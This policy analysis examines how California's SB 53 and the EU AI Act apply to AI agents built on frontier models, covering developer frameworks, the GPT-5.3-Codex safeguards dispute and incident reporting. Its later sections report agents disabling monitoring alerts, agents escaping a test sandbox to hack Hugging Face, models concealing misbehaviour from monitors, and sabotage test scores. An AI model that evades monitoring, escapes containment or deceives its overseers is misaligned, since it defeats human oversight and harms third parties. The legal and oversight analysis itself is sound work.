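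Whether or not D owes a new report, SB 53 also prohibits it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including when it launches the agent. Suppose D wrote in its January report that M posed little risk of a cyberattack because a person would have to carry out every step. Leaving that dated report online in June is probably harmless. Linking to it from the agent's launch page as M's current safety report would be much riskier, because customers would read an old claim about a chatbot as a claim about the agent. The law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, but D would probably struggle to rely on that exception because its own engineers wrote the scaffold that made the claim untrue.

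SB 53's good-faith rule covers only statements, so it doesn't protect D if D wrongly but honestly decides that the agent doesn't need a report. Industry groups asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, but the Legislature did not add this to the bill it passed.

California has no scheduled occasion to clarify what "substantially modified" means. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, the Department of Technology's yearly review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not that phrase. The September amendments also removed the Attorney General's power to update by regulation which developers the law covers. The Attorney General can still bring a case against a developer that launches an agent without a report. Such a launch would be easy to notice, because anyone can compare the date of D's latest public report with the release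 date of its agent.

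## Where have developers drawn the line, and has any regulator challenged them?

The largest developers have published Frameworks, but these rarely include a clear rule for when a model that has already been assessed must be assessed again because it has become an agent. OpenAI comes closest, since it takes into account the ways it builds a model into its own products. The most prominent public challenge came from a campaign group, which accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking its own safety rules. California's Attorney General would not say whether there was an investigation. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August.

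### What the published documents count as a change

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep two documents, one to meet legal requirements and one for their own policy. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its Framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its Framework under the EU Code of Practice. The company's older Preparedness Framework still sets out how it wants to manage severe risks, including where that goes beyond the law.

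Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic says it will also use the framework to meet other legal requirements, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy stays voluntary.

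Google's rules are in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, now at version 3.1. xAI (2025) stated in December that its Framework complied with SB 53, and a new version (xAI, 2026) took effect on 30 June. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Meta's Frontier AI Framework among twelve such policies. Meta has not signed the Code, so the Code does not oblige it to write one.

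Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* covers two of the rules that bear most directly on agents. One is Google's promise to evaluate certain updates, which Gallagher quotes. The other is a limit that xAI set in August 2025, based on MASK, a test of how often a model lies. The article is written from the side of the Midas Project, the group that accused OpenAI.

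| Developer | Published rule that could apply to an agent | Do tools, scaffolds or autonomy count? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Update the Model Report if further training materially changes capabilities, or if a model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk" | Yes, if they materially increase risk |
| Google | Evaluate an update that brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" | Apparently, if they improve performance enough |
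| Anthropic | Evaluate frontier models against tiers of capability; the company's summary names no event that requires a new evaluation | The summary covers sabotage and loss of control but does not mention scaffolds |
| xAI (2025 version) | Do not deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK | xAI did not apply the limit to a model for coding |

None of these rules uses SB 53's phrase "substantially modified", although a large frontier developer's Framework must describe how the developer decides when a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure. OpenAI's document doesn't define the phrase. OpenAI could argue that its rules on updating Model Reports serve this purpose, because it treats Model Reports and SB 53's transparency reports as one document. But it applies those rules to models subject to the EU AI Act, so a model that OpenAI offered only in the United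 States would have no published test for substantial modification.

Anthropic has proposed a federal law under which developers would update a model's system card if they "substantially modified" the model. Anthropic's summary of the proposal doesn't define the phrase either.

### If D had copied OpenAI's rules

If D had used OpenAI's wording in its own Framework, the first test would not apply to the June agent, because launching it involves no further training. The second test would apply, because D is building M into one of its own products. D would have to assess M again and update its Model Report if the browser, the command line and the hours of unsupervised work materially increased M's risks. OpenAI has therefore accepted, at least for models it offers in the EU, that a scaffold can make an assessment out of date.

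In several places, though, OpenAI commits to less than the Code requires. The Code normally requires an update every six months, but OpenAI promises only to "determine whether to update" its Report, and considers an update unnecessary if the model's *capabilities* have not materially changed. The Code's equivalent exception also requires unchanged propensities and affordances. If D decided that its agent increased M's risks only slightly, it could skip the July update under OpenAI's wording but not under the Code.

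OpenAI's rule on integrations also mentions only OpenAI's own systems, so S's agent, which another company builds, would have to qualify on some other ground. OpenAI presents its grounds as examples, so there may be others.

The triggers for lighter tests are looser still. OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run such tests, for instance when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. A new scaffold could fall under the second example, but only after someone at OpenAI believes it has materially changed the model's risk, which is what the test is supposed to check. The triggers the Code suggests, such as a change in affordances or in the computing power available to a running model, would apply earlier, because an engineer can see that a product now has a command line without first judging how dangerous it is.

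OpenAI's published text is a summary, and the full Framework that the AI Office receives may be stricter. One rule in the summary is well suited to agents. OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because later scaffolds may get more out of it. A developer that fully applied this rule would leave a margin in its assessment of a model for agents it launches months later.

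Other developers could write a clearer rule without much difficulty. METR (2025) released an example Framework that anyone may copy, based mainly on the Code, with separate parts on timing and on "similarly safe or safer" models. Vague rules also make developers hard to compare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that companies could improve substantially by adopting their rivals' best practices, but concluded that without more specific, binding commitments or independent oversight, outsiders have little basis for judging whether current practices are adequate.

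### What came with the launches

OpenAI has published full system cards for agents, including a separate one for ChatGPT agent, which it released in July 2025. It later called ChatGPT agent its first deployment of "a system at high biological capability". OpenAI was therefore applying a severe-risk rating to a product with tools, which EU law would class as a system rather than a model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), released in February with a model for coding agents, covers both the model and the software around it. For example, it explains that Codex agents run in a sealed-off environment with network access off by default, and that users can loosen both restrictions. OpenAI also included its usual tests of harmful conversations, but said it did not believe they reflected the real-world risks of a model built for coding. If D relied on its January chatbot tests for the June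 agent, it would be using the kind of evidence that OpenAI discounted.

But GPT-5.3-Codex had new weights, so it resembles D's September release (Case 2) more than the June agent (Case 1). SB 53 would probably have required a report for it under any reading of "substantially modified".

Google's update of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model spends longer reasoning, is closer to Case 1, although Deep Think is not an agent. Google released the update on 12 February 2026 without publishing new risk evaluations. The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the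 release was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

If Google's account is right, the company took the position D would take in June, that the same assessment still covers the same model. But the score had risen by more than 50 percentage points, which looks like the "material increase in performance" that triggers a new evaluation under Google's own rule. Google says it did evaluate, and the promise Gallagher quotes doesn't include publishing the results. If Gallagher is right, the public used a new model for seven days before Google published its card. SB 53 requires a transparency report no later than the deployment of a new frontier model, so Google would find that delay harder to defend.

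Gallagher's case has weaknesses. The inference about the model rests mostly on timing, and only Google's records could settle it. The comparison is also with ordinary Gemini 3 Pro rather than the previous version of Deep Think, so some of the gain may have come from the mode, not the update.

Google (2026) says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, while applications built on those models go through centralised risk reviews and several other forums. An agent built on an existing model would presumably go through the application reviews, and the reviewers would have to notice that the agent changes the risks of the underlying model.

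xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 shows a third approach. One week after xAI published its 50% limit on MASK, it released this coding model with a score of 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI's justification was that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. That reason would make sense for a model that only completes lines of code, since there are few people for it to lie to. It makes much less sense for an agent that reports on its own work. A user who approves an agent's commands relies on the agent's account of what it has done, so D should want its June agent to be more honest than its chatbot. The release came in August 2025, four months before SB 53 took effect, so xAI had broken at most a voluntary promise.

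### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI published the GPT-5.3-Codex system card on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

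OpenAI uses three sets of tests as warning signs, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all of them. It solved 12 of 15 scenarios simulating attacks on computer networks, compared with eight for the earlier GPT-5.2-Codex. A scenario counted as solved if at least one of 16 attempts worked. The model did no better than its predecessor on professional hacking exercises, and it solved none of a harder set of multi-stage scenarios run by Irregular, a security company. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level, but it applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

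In response to the rating, OpenAI added safeguards against people misusing the model. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored its use automatically, and asked people who often did high-risk security work to verify their identity. The dispute was about a second set of safeguards, meant to keep the model itself from acting against its developer's wishes.

The Midas Project said the Preparedness Framework required this second set of measures for any model with a High cyber rating, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, says the measures are meant to stop an AI from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project argued that SB 53 had made the Framework's promises legally binding.

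OpenAI had partly anticipated the complaint in a note in the system card. It said it had recently realised that the Framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that a High cyber rating alone required these safeguards for any internal use of a model. It meant to require them only when a model has High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It promised to make this explicit in a later version. A spokesperson told Fortune that OpenAI was confident it complied with SB 53, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests. Internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this judgement.

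Several critics rejected the explanation. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and the researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't prove that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already ranked first in measurements of autonomous work. The group also said that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

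OpenAI's rule makes some sense as a matter of risk. A model that can write an exploit but loses track of its task after an hour is unlikely to sabotage a research project without anyone noticing. A stricter rule could also discourage caution. OpenAI gave the model a High rating on suspicion, and if every such rating automatically required a second, more expensive set of safeguards, the next company would have a reason to rate its model lower. Gallagher reports a similar concern from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Karnofsky said the policy's earlier, stricter form created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

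OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the High level of cyber capability, so it assumed that it had. But it assumed that the model had not reached the level of long-range autonomy that mattered, although it said it had no robust tests or thresholds for this and relied on proxies such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. If a company is cautious about the first half of a two-part test and optimistic about the second, the precautionary rating protects people only from misuse.

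Some evidence in the same card also counts against the optimistic half. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that the model's attack results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave it an average sabotage score of 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that depend on what a model cannot do. None of this proves that the model could carry out a long, hidden act of sabotage. Hunting for bugs for tens of hours shows only persistence. Apollo's tasks were short and told the model to commit sabotage, and Apollo also found that the model rarely deceived anyone covertly. Still, the evidence makes the lack of a proper autonomy test more serious.

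OpenAI's interpretation also makes the scaffold more important. A model can work for much longer if its scaffold compresses old parts of the record to make room for new ones, as OpenAI's did in its tests. Suppose D's Framework contained the same two-part rule, and M's hacking skills already satisfied the first part in January. As a chatbot, M could not work for hours at a time. If D's engineers wrote a scaffold that let it keep going all day, M could satisfy the second part too, and D would need the extra safeguards even though it had not changed M.

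### What happened afterwards

The California Attorney General's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's AI safety laws, but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Nolan described the case as a possible first test of SB 53. Gallagher, writing after 20 March, mentions no action by the Attorney General and notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a company releases a model.

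In May, OpenAI named its new Frontier Governance Framework as the document that satisfies SB 53. The second of its three cyber risk tiers repeats much of the old definition of High capability, but the document doesn't specify particular safeguards for that tier. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. The Midas Project's complaint would be much harder to make under this text, because no one could point to a specific safeguard that was missing. On 10 September, ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company policies, recorded only formatting changes to the Framework's web page.

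This may simply reflect legal caution, since a company that has just learned how closely outsiders read its safety rules has good reason to have lawyers review the next draft. It isn't necessarily an admission that the February complaint had merit.

### How a company's own wording becomes enforceable

SB 53 lets each large frontier developer choose its own safeguards, then requires it to follow its own Framework. An analysis for the California Legislature lists failure to comply with that Framework among the grounds for a civil penalty.

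Suppose D wrote in its Framework, "Before release, we will run our full set of cyberattack tests on any product that lets M execute commands without approval." Skipping those tests in 2025 would have brought D only some bad press, but skipping them in June 2026 would break the law. The Attorney General would only have to show that D made the promise and did not keep it, not that the agent was dangerous or had harmed anyone, or that M was "substantially modified".

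If D had instead written, "We will conduct further tests where appropriate," the Attorney General would have to prove that tests were appropriate and that D had no good reason to think otherwise, even though D knows far more about M. A careful lawyer would choose this wording, though it is nearly useless to the public.

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute raises another problem, because OpenAI and its critics understand the same sentence in its Framework differently. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the Framework it published, which suggests that a court should ask how a reasonable reader would understand the words and give much less weight to what the company privately meant. OpenAI could reply that a Framework is a technical document, and that the reasonable reader is an expert who knows why autonomy matters. However, the critics Gallagher and Nolan cite study these documents closely, and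 they did not find the wording ambiguous.

A developer can change its Framework, but it must publish any materially modified version, with reasons, within 30 days of the change. OpenAI promises the same in its document. D could therefore drop its commitment to test agents, provided it did so before the June launch and not after someone complained. Because of the 30-day window, the public might not see the new text until the agent was already on sale. A note in a system card, like OpenAI's, is a clumsy way to make such a change because it leaves the Framework's text as it was.

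Developers can further reduce their legal exposure by keeping the document the law requires separate from a voluntary one. Gallagher criticises Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework as much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy, because the framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic says the voluntary policy describes best practices, which can go further than the law or differ from it. Anthropic has a point, because companies would write fewer detailed safety policies if every sentence could lead to a penalty. But a reader who finds a firm promise about agents in one of Anthropic's documents now has to check which document it is in.

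Gallagher reports Dean Ball's argument that SB 53 is right to leave the content of standards to technologists, because AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to define the best ones. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical standards but wants an independent body to write them, as accounting standards boards do for company accounts. Gallagher thinks an auditor alone would not be enough, because an auditor who checks a company against a weak Framework will find that the company complied.

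According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, California lawmakers added compulsory third-party evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the bill passed. On outside evaluation, the law now requires a developer to disclose only how far it used third-party evaluators. Illinois has since approved a similar bill, S.B. 315, that makes them compulsory. An outside evaluator could ask a developer why it had not tested its new agent, though it wouldn't settle what "substantially modified" means.

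### Penalties under the two laws

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is a tenth of what an earlier draft would have allowed, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, so if D launched an agent without five promised tests, D and the Attorney General could disagree about whether that was one violation or five.

The EU can fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million. If D's turnover were €2 billion, the two laws would compare as follows.

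| | SB 53 | AI Act rules for model providers |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | California Attorney General | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Highest penalty for D | $1 million per violation | €60 million |
| Can D be fined simply for breaking its own Framework? | Yes | No, but the breach may be evidence that D breached the Act |
| Can the enforcer order D to restrict or withdraw M? | SB 53 provides only for money penalties | Yes |

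SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is tiny for the largest companies. Gallagher cites reports that put Anthropic's revenue near $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU maximum for the same turnover would be about $600 million. SB 53 could still have an effect, because a court finding that a developer broke its published safety rules would matter to customers, insurers and other regulators. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called OpenAI's alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

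According to the Legislature's analysis, the penalty provision covers large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a transparency report when they substantially modify a model, but the provision sets no penalty if they don't.

### What the Commission can do with a request for information

The formal requests for information that the AI Office sent in August are an early step and don't mean that the Commission suspects a breach, but they are binding. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider for ignoring a request or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and the maximum fine is the same as for breaking the rules themselves.

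If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model. It can then ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

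If D had quietly decided that its June agent didn't justify an updated Model Report, the AI Office could ask in September for the record of that decision, the tests it was based on and a list of the tools in the scaffold. D would have to tell the Office if it had kept no record.

The AI Office has an advantage here over California's Attorney General, who will mostly learn about problems from public documents or employee reports. Public enforcement that depends on what companies disclose will tend to catch the more open ones first. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute began because OpenAI published its rating, its reasoning and the note about ambiguous wording. A developer that published less would have given the Midas Project less to object to, as happened with Deep Think, where the evidence was a benchmark score and a one-week gap.

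### Federal attempts to override state law

The Trump administration has opposed state laws on AI since 2025, but SB 53 remains in force. CSIS traces the main steps up to June 2026:

- In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it.
- In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funding.
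- In December 2025, an executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws".
- In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress pass a light-touch national law overriding existing and future state AI laws.

An executive order can't repeal a California statute. To block SB 53, the task force would have to persuade a court that it conflicts with federal law or the US Constitution. Congress could override SB 53 directly by passing a law, but it had not done so by late November, when the FRONTIER Act was still pending.

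The administration has meanwhile become more worried about the models themselves. CSIS links the change to Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026, after reports that it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The White House briefly considered requiring government review before release, but in June it settled on a voluntary system in which companies can give the government early access. On 12 June, the federal government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. This was a far more drastic intervention than anything SB 53 allows, and it concerned who could use the models, not whether Anthropic had reported on them properly.

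Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes a national frontier AI regulator, funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, like the body that supervises US stockbrokers. Unlike a legislature, such a regulator could quickly decide whether a new scaffold requires a new assessment. But its funding, and probably much of its expertise, would come from the companies it regulates.

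If Congress overrode SB 53, D's EU duties would not change, but Californians would lose the only one of the two laws that requires D to publish a full report on M. The AI Office would still receive D's Model Report, but the public never sees most of it. If Congress replaced SB 53 with something like Anthropic's proposal, which would require developers to update system cards when they "substantially modified" a model, D would still have to decide whether its June agent counted as a substantially modified version of M, but under federal law.

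## Do the laws cover agents used only inside the company, and which incidents must be reported?

Both laws cover an agent that D uses only inside the company. SB 53 explicitly covers internal use and requires D to send summaries of its risk assessments to the state, by default every three months. The AI Act's model duties apply to models placed on the EU market, so they cover the internal agent mainly because D already sells M there. The EU rules on reporting incidents are stricter. Under the Code of Practice, D must report a serious cyberattack by its model within five days, while SB 53 mostly requires a report only after a death or an injury.

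### Case 4 under SB 53

In Case 4, D runs an agent built on M for its own staff only. Suppose the agent rewrites D's code and can change settings in D's security systems. D doesn't have to publish a transparency report for it, because SB 53 doesn't count using a model only inside the company, or letting an outside firm test it, as deployment.

D's Framework has to cover the agent, though. According to AGORA's copy of the law, a large frontier developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the people and software overseeing it. The law doesn't define "extensively". A week-long trial by three engineers probably wouldn't count, but an agent that writes half of D's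 code clearly would. The second requirement has no such threshold, so D can't ignore a small pilot if the agent could switch off D's monitoring.

In early October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

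D must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* quotes this duty. If D assessed the agent in April 2026, the summary would normally reach the state by July. D may choose another "reasonable" schedule if it tells the office in writing, and the law sets no maximum interval. A yearly summary would be hard to call reasonable for an agent that gets new tools every month.

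The duty has two weak points. First, D only has to summarise the assessments it makes, so if its Framework doesn't require a new assessment when the agent gets new tools, the next summary may contain nothing new. Second, the law doesn't define "internal use". Its definition of catastrophic risk lists a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model as separate activities, so D could argue that test runs are part of development and don't belong in the summaries. The better answer is that a company testing an agent is using it, and that a test can go wrong in the same way as ordinary work. But D's argument is serious, and the best-known incident of 2026 happened during a test.

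According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, lawmakers removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Smaller frontier developers don't have to send summaries.

### Case 4 under the AI Act

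M has been on the EU market since January, so D already has the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. The European Commission treats a model's use as part of its lifecycle, and the internal agent is a use of M, so D must consider the agent in its continuous risk assessment. If the agent's access to D's security systems materially undermines the January justification, D must update its Model Report, as it would for an agent it sold.

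The agent is also an AI system. Under Article 3(11) of the Act, a company puts a system into service if it supplies the system for its own use in the EU. The ban on manipulative practices and the transparency rules apply to the agent if D's staff in Dublin use it, but probably not if only the staff in California do. Neither the ban nor the transparency rules deal with the risk that the agent sabotages D's security.

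A model that D never releases is a harder case. Suppose D trains a more capable successor, P, with 5×10^26 FLOP and uses it only to run agents inside the company. Three parts of the Act bear on P:

- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market.
- Article 3(63) leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before release out of the definition of a general-purpose model.
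- Recital 97 says the duties should not apply to a company's own model used for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for third parties and don't affect people's rights.

The recital's conditions matter most for P. An agent that tidies D's meeting notes meets them, but one that writes and maintains the software D uses to serve its customers arguably doesn't, because D couldn't provide the service without it. On that reading, D has in effect placed P on the market without selling access to it. D could reply that the agent is useful but not essential, since its engineers could do the same work more slowly. This reply gets weaker as D depends more on the agent.

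### How far "development" and "use" in the Code reach

The Code of Practice often covers models that a company has not put on the market. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, a signatory's Framework must take account of models the company is developing or using, as well as those it offers on the market. Light evaluations also start before release, and Measure 4.2 requires a signatory to find the risks acceptable before it proceeds. The Code's security rules treat models as possible insider threats, which might copy their own weights out of the company or sabotage its work.

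For M, these references remove most doubt. D can't argue that Measure 4.2 concerns only products, because it covers use in plain words.

They help less with P. D must complete the full assessment "at least before placing the model on the market", and the Code sets no equivalent deadline before internal use. D could therefore use P inside the company for nine months after only lighter tests. D would probably have to notify the European Commission that P exceeds the compute threshold, and the Code requires D to confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying. The AI Office would therefore know that P exists, but it would normally get no Model Report until D prepared a release.

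The Code also can't create duties that the Act doesn't contain. If P falls outside the Act while D uses it only internally, the Commission probably couldn't fine D for failing to follow the Code for P. After P's release, the AI Office could still ask what D had known and when. The references to development and use therefore matter most for a model that D eventually sells.

| What D runs inside the company | SB 53 | AI Act and Code |
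|---|---|---|
| An agent on M, which D also sells | Framework covers it; summaries to the state | Part of M's continuous assessment; updated Model Report if the justification no longer holds |
| An agent on P, which D never sells | The same | Code calls for light tests and acceptable risk; legal force doubtful |
| Any agent on N, below both thresholds | No duties | No systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates N |

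When an agent is used only inside the company, employees may be the only people who can tell a regulator that something is wrong. SB 53 protects certain employees who report severe risks. In July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter considered EU protection for employees who report risks inadequate, and recommended a dedicated channel at the AI Office that allows anonymous communication.

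### What SB 53 counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 bases its incident rules on catastrophic risk, the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction or doing one of two things an agent could do, which are committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, and evading the control of its developer or user.

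The words "single incident" could matter a great deal for agents. Suppose D's agent attacks 300 companies in one weekend and each loses $4 million. The $1.2 billion total exceeds the threshold if the attacks count as one incident, but no company's loss comes near it if they count as 300. A court would probably treat attacks by the same agent for the same goal as one incident, but the law doesn't specify this.

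A critical safety incident is one of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It doesn't count if this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

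The first three categories all require harm. According to the Assembly analysis, changes to the bill limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". If a thief copied all of M's weights and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require D to report the theft to California.

The second category is ambiguous. On a strict reading, a catastrophic risk materialises only when more than 50 people are killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion is lost. On a looser reading, it could also materialise when an agent carries out the kind of unsupervised cyberattack that creates the risk, even if the damage is small. The strict reading fits the words better, because the definition of the risk includes the size of the harm.

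The fourth category is the only one that can apply before anybody is harmed, and it covers the main danger in Case 4. If D's agent deleted its entries from a security log to hide from D that it had widened its permissions, D would probably have to report it. If the agent only used a permission that D had forgotten to remove, it would not be deceiving D.

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report includes the date, a short description, the reasons why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can report incidents too. From January 2027, the office must publish anonymised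 totals each year for the Legislature and the Governor.

### What the EU counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
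- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Commitment 9 of the Code sets fixed deadlines for the first report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

| What the incident involves | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
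| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights, a model copying itself out, and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. Until the incident is resolved, the signatory must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

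The Act's own definition doesn't include the cybersecurity category, so D could argue that a break-in counts only if it also causes one of the four listed results. This argument would hardly matter if the break-in exposed Europeans' personal data, because D's agent would probably also have caused a breach of data protection duties. It would be stronger if the break-in exposed only software. However, the Code names cyberattacks as a type of serious incident with its own deadline, and signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose. If the category applied only when another already did, it would still shorten the deadline, but it would rarely cover attacks caught early.

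Signatories also recognise in a recital that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. They recognise too that they must collect relevant information before an incident happens, because records may be lost or overwritten by the time they learn of it. For D's internal agent, this means keeping logs that the agent can't edit.

The two laws can give opposite answers about the same event in Case 4:

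| What D's internal agent does | SB 53 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Copies M's weights to an outside server, and nobody is hurt | Only if it deceived D in the way the fourth category describes | Report within 5 days |
| Breaks into a supplier's servers and reads its files | Usually no report | Report within 5 days if the breach is serious |
| Hides its actions from D's monitoring, with no further harm | Probably a report within 15 days | No incident report; D may have to update its Model Report |
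| Disrupts a hospital's computers, and a patient dies | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if others are in imminent danger | Report within 10 days, or 2 if the disruption is serious and irreversible |

In Case 3, S has no duty under either set of rules unless its agent is a high-risk system. If S's agent broke into a server, D would have to report the break-in once D learned that M was involved. The Code requires D to make it easy for companies like S to tell D about such incidents.

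### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their sealed-off environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to OpenAI's account, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse cyber tasks so that it could measure their hacking skills. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

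This was close to what SB 53's drafters had in mind, since agents carried out a cyberattack without supervision and evaded their developer's control. But the state said the hack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The state's conclusion makes sense for the first three categories, because nobody was hurt, nobody has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion, and the agents attacked someone else's servers without taking a frontier model's weights.

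The fourth category requires deception, which the escape may not have involved. The exclusion for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because it covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI was testing hacking skills, not deception. But a model can escape through a flaw in its test environment without deceiving anyone. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of the escape in the preceding weeks, which suggests poor monitoring more than successful deception. He also alleges that OpenAI's models in general "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". If the agents at Hugging Face did that to hide their escape, the case for a report would be much stronger.

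Experts also disagree about whether OpenAI meaningfully lost control. Nathan Calvin of Encode told KQED that this was the first very big example of an AI breaking out of its test environment. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that people were confusing autonomy with a badly specified goal, because OpenAI had told the models to score as well as possible on a hacking test. The dispute doesn't affect SB 53's third category, which requires an injury regardless. It could affect whether a model "evades" control, but a model can do that while pursuing exactly the goal it was given.

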